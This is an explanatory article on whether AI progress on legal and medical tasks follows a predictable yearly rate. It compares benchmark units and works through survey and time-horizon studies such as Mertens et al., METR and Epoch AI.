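# Does AI Improve at a Steady, Predictable Rate on Legal and Medical Tasks?

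## What "10 percent better every year" could mean

Legal and medical knowledge work is the reading, reasoning and writing in the two professions, such as finding the rule that governs a dispute, drafting a contract, diagnosing an illness from its symptoms or summarising a patient's record. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, attempt all of these tasks with varying success, which researchers measure with standardised tests. Developers release new models every few months, so the results form a series over time, and people try to estimate a rate of progress from it.

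People often sum up that series by saying that AI gets about 10 percent better at this kind of work each year, with gains that compound like interest. A law firm deciding how many trainees to hire, or a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool now or in three years, could use a reliable rate to estimate when a model will be good enough for a given job. But anyone who says "10 percent better" has to specify 10 percent of what, and the choice can move the estimated date by more than twenty years.

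### Where the figure comes from

We found no published source for the claim that AI gets 10 percent better every year at law and medicine, and no study of either profession that establishes it. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Nathan Labenz on the State of AI and Progress since GPT-4* (2024) has a chapter comparing coding with medicine and law, but it concerns adoption and regulation. Labenz, an entrepreneur who follows AI closely, argues that programmers took up AI quickly in part because they can run code and see at once whether it works, and that any field with such fast feedback has an advantage in both capability and adoption. He had expected a backlash from doctors and lawyers but says there had been little. His argument is a reason to expect AI to progress at a different speed in law and medicine than in coding, but he gives no yearly rate for either profession.

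*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) gives the closest published figure, though it covers text-based job tasks of all kinds. It estimates that AI's success rate on these tasks rose by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Someone could easily repeat "about ten points a year" as "10 percent a year", but nothing shows that the 10 percent figure arose this way. It is still a hypothesis, and no one can test it until its unit is specified.

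### How a benchmark produces a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a correct answer. Its makers or others give the tasks to different models and count the correct answers. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, a difference in score should reflect a difference between the models. The frontier score is the best score any model has reached on the benchmark by a given date, so it can rise or stay the same but never fall. It describes the best system in existence, which may not be the one a particular firm or clinic has bought.

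A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with questions on subjects from astronomy to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its history. When the test appeared in 2020, the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. These scores rose by about 14 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2023, but by only about 2 a year from 2023 to 2025.

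This does not show that the models themselves were improving more slowly, because by 2023 MMLU scores had little room left to rise. Around 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

Scores on a harder test don't simply continue the trend from an easier one. Humanity's Last Exam, which shares an author with MMLU, came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the leading score was 44.7%, a gain of 31 points, but a point on this test is not equivalent to a point on MMLU. Lee notes that there is no obvious way to compare scores across benchmarks. Ability scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a single score for each model from many benchmarks, are meant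 to make such comparisons possible. Anyone claiming an improvement of 10 percent a year therefore has to specify the test as well as the unit.

### Three kinds of professional test

The simplest kind of test is modeled on the qualifying exams for lawyers and doctors. The model gets a short case, a question and several options, one of which is right. A program can mark the answers in seconds, and the results are not open to dispute, but a model can score points by guessing. With four options, guessing alone yields 25% on average, and GPT-2, an early model, scored only slightly above that on MMLU, at 32.4%. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest blindly, a score of 60% means that it knows about 47% of them and a score of 70% means that it knows 60%, so a 10-point rise in score reflects a rise of about 13 points in the share of answers it knows.

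A second kind of test asks for an open-ended answer, such as a memo or a reply to a patient, because clients and patients do not ask multiple-choice questions. An expert writes a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain and gives each item a weight. If a tenant asks whether she can leave her lease early, for example, the rubric might award points for finding the break clause, working out the last day she can give notice, and warning her that unpaid rent could defeat her right to leave. A person or another AI model then checks the answer against each item.

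Two people who have graded the same answers can report quite different rates of improvement, because there are two usual ways to turn the ticks into a result. The rubric score is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. The stricter all-pass score is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every criterion. Suppose each task has ten equally weighted criteria, and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its rubric score is 90%, and its all-pass score is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the model improves until it meets each criterion 95% of the time, the rubric score rises by 5 points and the all-pass score by 25, to about 60%. Real criteria are less independent (a memo that misses the break clause will probably get the notice date wrong too), so the two scores diverge less in practice.

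The third kind of test is for agents, meaning AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as search, files and software. The model gets a folder of material and an assignment, such as checking fifty contracts for clauses that a merger would trigger, or preparing a referral letter from several years of hospital notes. It decides what to open and what to do next, and the grader judges the finished product, often with a rubric. These tests come closest to the job, since a mistake in the second step can ruin the tenth, as it can for a junior lawyer. They also take the most expert time to build and mark, so they tend to be small, which makes their scores noisy. On a test with 50 tasks, one extra success raises the score by 2 points. Long tasks also allow a measure that has no maximum, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success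 rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### Points, percent, errors and odds

Suppose the frontier score on a legal test is 60% this year and 66% next year. This change can be described in several ways. The score has risen by 6 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. It has also risen by 10 percent, because 6 is a tenth of 60. The error rate, the share of tasks failed, has fallen from 40% to 34%, a drop of 15 percent. The odds, successes divided by failures, have risen from 1.5 to 1.94, an increase of 29 percent.

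People switch between these units without saying so. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AI Stalling Out?*, a later podcast conversation, Labenz discusses SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts. One group of OpenAI's models scored about 50% on it, and a larger model, GPT-4.5, scored about 65%. He describes the gain as a third of what the earlier models had not known, though it is nearer 30 percent (15 points out of 50). His description is fair, but it makes the gain sound twice as large as "15 points" does.

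Counting errors is most useful where mistakes are expensive. If a model that checks prescriptions improves from 98% to 99%, its score rises by barely 1 percent, but it makes half as many mistakes for a hospital to catch and pay for. Error counts are harder to interpret near the top of a test. Once a model has only a few failures left, a difference of two or three questions can look like a large change in the error rate, and some of those failures may be due to flawed questions.

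Percentage growth is misleading when scores start near zero. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, reports that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The score rose by 67 percentage points and the error rate fell by 70 percent, but the score's growth was about 1,500 percent, mostly because it started so low. That growth rate could not have continued for another year, since even a perfect score in 2025 would have been a rise of only 39 percent.

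The growth may also compound, meaning that each year's 10% applies to the previous year's score rather than the starting score. A score of 60% that compounds this way gains 6 points in the first year, 6.6 in the second and 7.3 in the third, and reaches 96.6% after five years. Without compounding, it gains 6 points every year and reaches 90% after five years.

### One starting score, four forecasts

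The table shows the score that results from applying "10 percent better every year" to a frontier score of 60% in each of the four units.

| Years from now | Score grows by a tenth of itself | Score gains 10 points | Error rate shrinks by a tenth | Odds grow by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 66% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 80% | 68% | 64% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 71% | 67% |
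| 4 | 88% | 100% | 74% | 69% |
| 5 | 97% | impossible | 76% | 71% |
| 10 | impossible | impossible | 86% | 80% |
| Time to reach 95% | 4.8 years | 3.5 years | 20 years | 27 years |

In the first column, the score after *t* years is 60 × 1.1^*t*, which passes 100% after about 5.4 years. In the second, it is 60 + 10*t*, which reaches 100% after exactly 4 years. In the third, the share of tasks the model fails starts at 40% and is multiplied by 0.9 each year, so the score is 100 − 40 × 0.9^*t*. In the fourth, the odds of success start at 1.5 and grow to 1.5 × 1.1^*t*, and the score is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

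A hospital that will not use a tool until it scores 95% would wait three and a half years under the second reading and 27 years under the fourth.

The first two readings must eventually fail, because no score can exceed 100%. A score of 60% that compounds at 10 percent a year would reach that limit in a little over five years, and a score of 80% in a little over two. The limit already matters because many benchmark scores are high. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* raises the problem over a chart on which scores run from about 12% to about 94%. The essay argues that an exponential curve will generally struggle to fit results that span so much of the scale and come close to its upper end, and that a straight line would fit better. A rising straight line also reaches 100% eventually, so it can fit better only until then.

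A steady yearly improvement in the error rate or in the odds of a correct answer could in principle continue indefinitely, provided that the test has no faulty questions to hold the score down. An error rate that falls by a tenth each year approaches zero but never reaches it. Odds have no upper limit. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a score of 90%, and odds of 99 to 1 to a score of 99%.

When the odds grow at a steady rate, the score follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. When scores are low, the odds and the score are nearly equal (a score of 5% is odds of 0.053), so steady growth in the odds looks like compounding growth in the score. Around the middle, the curve is close to a straight line, and the score seems to gain a fixed number of points each year. Near the top, the yearly gains shrink and progress appears to slow. Observers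 looking at different stretches of the curve could therefore honestly report exponential, steady or slowing progress, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout.

If the odds of a correct answer grow by 10 percent a year, the score rises by at most about 2.4 points a year, and by that much only near 50%. Going from 60% to 70% in one year would take a 56 percent rise in the odds. Going from 70% to 80% would take a 71 percent rise, and going from 80% to 90% would take 125 percent. A score that climbs in equal steps towards the top of a test is therefore speeding up when measured by odds. It is also speeding up when measured by errors, since each step removes a larger share of the remaining failures. Whether progress is "steady" depends on the unit, as does the meaning of "10 percent better."

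People disagree about AI's actual record in four ways. Some think AI improves at professional work by a fairly even amount each year, and that planners can project the trend forward. Others think progress is exponential, so a fixed yearly gain badly understates what models will soon be able to do. A third group thinks the gains are shrinking or approaching a ceiling; the writer Cal Newport, whom The Cognitive Revolution quotes, went further and said that "progress on large language models has stalled". A fourth group thinks test scores cannot establish a rate, because the measured rate depends on the test and the unit at least as much as on the models.

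## The case that progress is steady and can be projected

People who hold this view think that AI improves at almost every kind of written work at once, and gradually enough that a firm or a government can anticipate the next stage. Some models get a lot of attention and others disappoint, but over several quarters the results improve at a fairly steady rate, which planners can use to project future performance.

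The best-known statement of this view is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. He writes that the public swings between believing AI is hitting a wall and getting excited about a new breakthrough, while throughout there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". He bases this on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He also says this steady progress could be fast, with AI more capable than any Nobel Prize winner possibly one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer.

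Amodei's sentence gives no unit, so nobody can check it against a figure such as 10 percent, and he runs a company that sells the systems he is describing. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a page of notes on the essay, raises another doubt by describing scaling laws as jagged up close and smooth only from a distance. It compares this reading to the way people kept reinterpreting Moore's law, the old rule about how quickly computer chips improve, so that it would still hold.

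### Asking the people who do the work

Mertens and colleagues at MIT have the most direct evidence for this view. They contrast two ways AI could take over tasks. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding in a short time, and the workers who do them get little warning. In a "rising tide", models get somewhat better at all tasks, long and short, and workers can see it happening.

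To find out which is happening, they started with the 18,786 task statements in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote assignments based on these, each about 150 words and containing all the facts needed to complete it. In one, a waiter whose till has broken must write out three separate bills for a table of five, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol.

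The researchers gave the assignments to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and limited each answer to 700 words. They used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit American workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. Each worker first confirmed that the assignment was realistic, then rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them.

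The ratings run from 1 to 9 and describe how a manager would see the answer:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful; needs substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful, but a person has to edit it |
| 7 | Usable as it stands, and just good enough |
| 8 | Usable as it stands, and as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable as it stands, and better than an average worker's |

Mertens and colleagues count a rating of 7 or more as a success. One failure was a set of restaurant bills in which the model charged each of two parties the full discounted price of a dish they had shared.

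The paper's April 2026 version covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,205 ratings, and a July revision expanded it to more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings. Across all the models, old and new, 60% of answers were at least minimally acceptable, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

### How success depends on length and date

The researchers then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how the odds of success change with other quantities, here the length of the task and the release date of the model. One of their published equations uses 8,953 ratings of frontier models, by which they mean a group of leading models in each quarter rather than the single best one. With task length in minutes, it is:

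log-odds of success = 0.650 − 0.387 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.369 × (years since January 2023)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a 90-minute task and a model released in mid-May 2024, about 1.37 years after the starting date, the three terms are 0.650, −0.756 and 0.506. Their sum is 0.40, which corresponds to odds of about 1.5 and a success rate of 60%. For a model released 15 months later, in mid-August 2025, the last term rises to 0.967 and the success rate rises to 70%.

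Task length has surprisingly little effect on the success rate. Over the whole sample, a task that takes ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. METR, a research organisation that tests AI mainly on software tasks, found a much steeper drop. The model's release date matters more, with each later year raising the odds of success by about 45%.

A rising tide also requires newer models to gain on long and short tasks alike. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of task length vary over time, and found no significant change. They also ran a separate regression for each quarter, without assuming a trend, and the results were close to the trend line.

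They offer one explanation of why success might follow such a curve. Suppose that a model fails a task as soon as it makes one fatal mistake, and that longer tasks contain more steps where it could make one. The number of steps a model gets through varies from task to task. If each year's models typically get through a fixed multiple of the steps that the previous year's models did, and the variation follows a suitable bell-shaped distribution, the odds of success grow by the same percentage every year. The small effect of length would then mean that long tasks contain few extra steps where a mistake would be fatal, or that the number of steps a model gets through varies so much by luck that the extra steps make little visible difference. The measured trend does not depend on this explanation, but it gives a reason why steady growth in the odds might be more than a coincidence.

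### The results for law and health

Law is where the models did worst. In the revised paper, workers accepted 49.8% of the answers to legal tasks, the lowest share among O\*NET's job families, which are broad groups of occupations. The breakdown of the first 17,205 ratings allows a comparison with health:

| Job family | Ratings | Answers at least just good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% |
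| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 1,395 | 65.9% |
| Healthcare support | 475 | 63.8% |
| All job families | 17,205 | 60% |

With only 250 ratings, the legal figure could be off by 6 points or more in either direction by chance alone. The gap between law and health is too large to be due to chance, but it may not be entirely a difference in the models' ability. Workers in each field graded the answers for that field, so a gap would also appear if legal workers graded more strictly.

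The sample also slightly under-represents occupations that require a postgraduate degree, which in the United States include lawyers and doctors. The legal family covers paralegals as well as lawyers, and the health families cover nurses, technicians and assistants as well as doctors. A hospital therefore can't treat the 65.9% as the share of a doctor's written work that a model does acceptably.

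For legal tasks, the estimated effect of length is close to zero, but its margin of error is so wide that models could be much worse at long legal tasks than at short ones, or even better. The study is therefore little help to a law firm deciding whether a model that writes a good short letter will also write a good long memo.

These percentages are averages over models released across more than two years, so they show a level of performance and not a rate of improvement. If both professions improve at the overall rate, with the odds rising 45% a year, the legal share would go from 46.8% to 56% in a year and the share for healthcare practitioners from 65.9% to about 74%. Law would take a little over two years to reach healthcare's starting level. But the assumption that both improve at the overall rate could easily be wrong, since an average over many occupations can rise steadily while one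 of them stalls.

### Which unit comes out near 10 percent

The April version reported that success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The July revision instead uses tasks of about an hour and a half, and success on those rose from 60% to just over 70% in the same period. The table converts both rises into yearly rates, treating the period as 15 months and "just over 70%" as exactly 70%.

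| Unit | April version: 50% to 65% | July revision: 60% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year | 12 | 8 |
| Yearly growth of the score | 23% | 13% |
| Yearly fall in the error rate | 25% | 21% |
| Yearly growth of the odds | 64% | 42% |

The yearly gain in points is the total rise divided by 1.25 years. For the other units, the yearly change is calculated as compound growth. In the April version, the score was multiplied by 1.3 in 1.25 years, or by 1.23 each year. Over the same period, the error rate fell from 50% to 35%, and the odds rose from 1 to 1.86.

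The April figures suggest faster growth partly because they are rounded. If the success rate had risen from 51% to 64%, the odds of success would have grown by about 53% a year instead of 64%. The regression avoids this problem by using every rating, and its estimate of 45% a year is close to the figure from the July revision.

Only the gain in percentage points is consistently close to ten. The revised paper's estimate is 7.9 to 10 points a year, depending on the length of the task, so "about 10 percentage points better each year" is a fair summary of this study's results for written work. The score's relative growth, 13% in the July figures, is also fairly close to ten, but only because the score started at 60%.

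The claim that a yearly 10 percent gain compounds does not fit the study well. In the researchers' equation, the odds compound, and they grow by more than 40 percent a year. The error rate also falls faster than 10 percent a year, a pace at which it would take 6.6 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it halves in 2.2 to 2.8 years for work that is just good enough, and in 3.2 to 4.5 years for work better than an average worker's, which is a fall of 14 to 19 percent a year. A buyer who needs excellent work should therefore expect slower progress than one who needs work that is just good enough.

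### Projecting the trend to 2029 and 2030

Readers can easily check the projection by hand using the halving time of the failure rate. According to the April version, models failed about 35% of the three-to-four-hour tasks in the third quarter of 2025. Four years later, in the summer of 2029, that rate would be 13% if it halved every 2.8 years, or 10% if it halved every 2.2 years. Models would then succeed on 87% to 90% of these tasks.

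The April version projected a wider range for 2029, 80% to 95%, because it covered tasks of many lengths. In the third quarter of 2025, the fitted success rate was about 60% on tasks that take a person 24 hours and about 79% on tasks that take five minutes. Applying the slower halving time to the long tasks and the faster one to the short tasks gives 85% and 94% in 2029, which spans most of the published range.

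The July revision projects success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, and simple arithmetic gives a figure in that range. Models failed 30% of 90-minute tasks in 2025. If that failure rate halved every 2.5 years, it would fall to 7.5% in five years, for a success rate of 92.5%. At stricter standards, the revision projects 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for work better than that.

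If the error rate instead shrank by only a tenth each year, the success rate would be 82% in the summer of 2030. The halving time is approximate. Mertens and colleagues measured it around the end of 2024, and under their equation it gets shorter as errors become rarer, so a different curve would change the forecast.

Mertens and colleagues think that governments still have time to build institutions that can handle disruption to the labour market, because AI will take several years to improve and people can see the improvement coming. They also point out a drawback, which is that the improvement is broad and leaves few kinds of text-based work out of AI's reach.

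Even a success rate of 92.5% would leave about one answer in thirteen needing more work, and a reviewer who can't tell which one has to read all thirteen. Mertens and colleagues similarly think widespread automation may still be some time away in fields with a low tolerance for errors.

### How well the evidence holds up

The design avoids some common problems with benchmarks. Workers began rating answers in September 2025 and rated old and new models in the same survey, so the trend can't come from graders becoming more generous between 2024 and 2025. The assignments were newly written, so the models had probably not seen them in training. But GPT-5 wrote the assignments and was also one of the models tested. It may have had an advantage on assignments in its own style, which would make the newest models look a little better than they are.

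The most obvious weakness is that the trend covers only six quarters, in which success on a typical task rose by 10 to 15 points. Over so short a period, a steady rise looks much like the start of a slowdown or an acceleration. The quarterly results fit the trend line closely, which shows that there was no dramatic change in those 15 months but is weak evidence about the next five years.

The group of frontier models also changed from quarter to quarter, so part of the measured trend could come from which models were in it. The group had three members in the second quarter of 2024 (Claude Opus 3, GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B) and nine in the third quarter of 2025, including smaller models such as GPT-5 mini and o4 mini. The researchers got broadly similar results with a stricter definition of the frontier, but under that definition Qwen 2 72B is the only model in the first quarter, so the trend line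 can easily start too low or too high.

The limits on the assignments matter more for law and medicine. Each assignment fits in a paragraph and contains everything the model needs to know. A lawyer often has to find the relevant facts in a client's files, and a doctor has to decide which questions to ask the patient. The study leaves out this work, along with tasks that involve opening documents, using software or going back and forth with other people.

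The limits may also help explain why task length made so little difference. One assignment, listed in the paper as a week's work, is to create a nine-month leadership programme at a company with 1,200 employees. A model can answer with a 700-word plan, which the worker then judges. Writing a convincing outline of a week's work is easier than doing the work, so the study may overstate how well models handle long tasks.

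Another limitation is that only one worker rated each set of five answers, and six months' experience was enough to qualify. Mertens and colleagues excluded about 35% of the data they collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems. But a worker may find an answer usable without checking that it is right. A legal memo that cites a nonexistent case can read well, and so can a medication plan with the wrong dose. If newer models write more persuasively, workers may accept more of their answers even where the content has not improved as much. The study has no independent check on correctness that could separate more persuasive writing from better content.

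Mertens and colleagues warn against reading a success rate as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate. Supplying a model with the right information may be difficult, expensive or restricted by law, and some uses would not pay for themselves. They also suspect that the occupations they found hardest to survey are harder to automate, which would make their averages too high.

The researchers with the best evidence for a steady trend call their projection an upper bound. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, which they say might not happen given the cost of ever more computing power, physical limits on better chips, and signs that improvements in algorithms are slowing. So if the trend changes, they think progress will probably slow.

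Their equation can already be tested on newer models. For 90-minute tasks, it predicts a success rate of about 77% for frontier models released in the third quarter of 2026. Repeating the survey with those models and the same standards would nearly double the length of the record. A result near 77% would make the steady view considerably stronger, while 72% or 85% would suggest that 15 months was too short a period to measure the slope.

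## The case that progress is exponential

Supporters of the exponential view think an estimate of 10 percent a year is far too low. They measure progress by the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to published estimates, this length doubles every four to seven months. At 10 percent a year, it would take more than seven years to double.

Most of these estimates come from METR, whose software tests showed AI's success rate falling steeply as tasks get longer. Much of the disagreement is about whether a trend found mainly in software also holds for legal memos and diagnoses.

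### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the time horizon, ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so easy and hard tests fit on one scale.

METR first timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from three collections. It used three because, as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the original study. One collection has 66 short steps from software work, each taking 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has much longer problems, on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

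METR then gave the same tasks to the models and scored their attempts automatically. In early 2025, the best models succeeded at almost all the tasks that take people less than four minutes, and at fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours. For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

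log-odds of success = *b* × log₂(*H* ÷ *t*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the logarithm is zero, so the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a horizon of one hour and *b* is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the model succeeds 77% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, and the model succeeds 23% of the time. The hour is how long the task takes a person. The model may finish in minutes, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in an hour.

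In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and says that a graph based on it does not address reliability at all. Few clients would accept a lawyer who is right half the time. On the illustrative curve, a firm that requires 80% success could give the model only tasks of up to 12 minutes, and one that requires 99% could give it only tasks of up to 18 seconds.

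Supporters of the exponential view can reply that requiring a higher success rate only delays when models reach a given task length. If *b* stays the same, the horizons for 80% and 99% success grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon. With a doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would reach one hour about nine months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about two and a half years after. METR's 80% horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons but have grown at a similar rate. But Marcus points out that there are no data for 95% or 99%. Nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape at those levels, since a model might make a small number of mistakes on tasks of any length.

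The tasks also differ from much professional work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a mistake. A lawyer negotiates against an opponent and can lose a case by missing one deadline. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well.

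### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. More recent accounts of its chart put the doubling time at about four months, and the latest puts it at 3.6 months. The table compares these rates with growth of 10 percent a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
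| 7.3 years (10 percent a year) | 1.1 times | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 hours |

These are working hours, so 64 hours is more than a week and a half of full-time work.

Individual models show the same pattern. Lee lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.7 months.

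The last of these figures is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the GPT-4 figure is exact, the doubling time could therefore be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.6 months. This makes it hard to tell whether progress has sped up recently, but even the slower rate is more than fourfold growth a year.

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find that model's limit, and it was running out of them. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in its progress report for February, it described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. In March, METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, they grow enough to offset a 20% cut in less than six weeks. The design of the chart is also open to statistical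 criticism, but an error that affects all models equally leaves the doubling time unchanged.

Even forecasters who follow the chart closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she concluded that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

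### What a doubling means for a task of fixed length

A model that can handle longer tasks helps a patient who needs a diagnosis only if it is also more likely to be right about her. The curve lets us convert an increase in the length of tasks a model can handle into an increase in its chance of success, because each doubling of *H* adds *b* to the log-odds of success on every task.

With *b* at 0.6, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 1.8, so a success rate of 60% rises to 73%. If length has less effect on success, *b* is smaller and a doubling raises the success rate by less. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, length had so little effect that doubling the horizon would raise a 60% success rate only to about 63%.

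The study presents its results as evidence of gradual progress, but its equation also gives a time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. That length grows ninefold each year, or doubles every 3.8 months. The same ratings therefore support both a gain of about ten percentage points a year and a ninefold increase in the time horizon. A law firm that heard only the second figure would expect the memos it gets to change much more than the study found.

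The resulting horizons are about 16 hours for frontier models in May 2024 and about 250 hours, or six weeks of a lawyer's work, in August 2025. These figures are hard to believe as measures of what models can do. The horizons are long mostly because the listed length of a task had little effect on the ratings.

Even after this conversion, AI seems to be improving faster on software tasks. Three doublings a year with *b* at 0.6 would multiply the odds of success on a fixed task by about six each year. In the survey of written work, the odds grew by about 45% a year. The value of 0.6 is only illustrative, but the two rates would match only if *b* were about 0.12, which is close to the survey's figure. In METR's results, success falls much more steeply than that as tasks get longer. The large doubling rates are therefore good evidence of very fast progress on the kind of task METR tests, but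 weak evidence that AI is improving at the same speed on memos and diagnoses.

### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by updating METR's measurements. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

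On tasks that a program can check, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be at the top of the range that Cotra thought likely for the end of 2026, though the comparison is rough because the tasks are new.

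The results were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble parts of professional work. A senior lawyer reviewing a junior's brief, for example, also has to judge whether an argument is good without an answer key.

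The difference may come from how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt many problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, and MIT Technology Review credits it with much of the progress in those two fields. In law and medicine, a program can check some things, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a dose exceeds the safe maximum, but it can't easily check others, such as whether a client should have settled. If this explanation is right, AI should improve first at the checkable parts of each profession.

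Judgement is also improving, according to the same summary. METR rates some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal ratings can't establish a rate of improvement, and could fit either a steady or an exponential trend. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

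Companies' own records also suggest that everyday work is harder than the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on such work are far shorter than METR-based projections imply.

### Whether progress has sped up

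An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, but some forecasters expect each doubling to come sooner than the last. They argue that an AI able to do any ten-year project would be unlikely to fail at a 160-year one, so the horizon must jump at some point. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months.

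One objection is that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty when the task is very hard. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians would never have managed it. A seven-year horizon would therefore mean something quite different from the ability to do seven years of routine work.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests for acceleration on four measures: Epoch's own Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means that the horizon itself is growing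 exponentially, so acceleration on that measure means faster-than-exponential growth.

A flexible curve can fit past results well and still predict badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve only to results up to a cutoff date, measured how far its predictions missed later results, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. Its main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the results best overall, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. This is evidence for a single change of pace around late 2024, but it gives little support to the idea that every doubling comes sooner than the last. However,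 Epoch found that several accelerating curves also predicted well, and it could not determine a precise rate.

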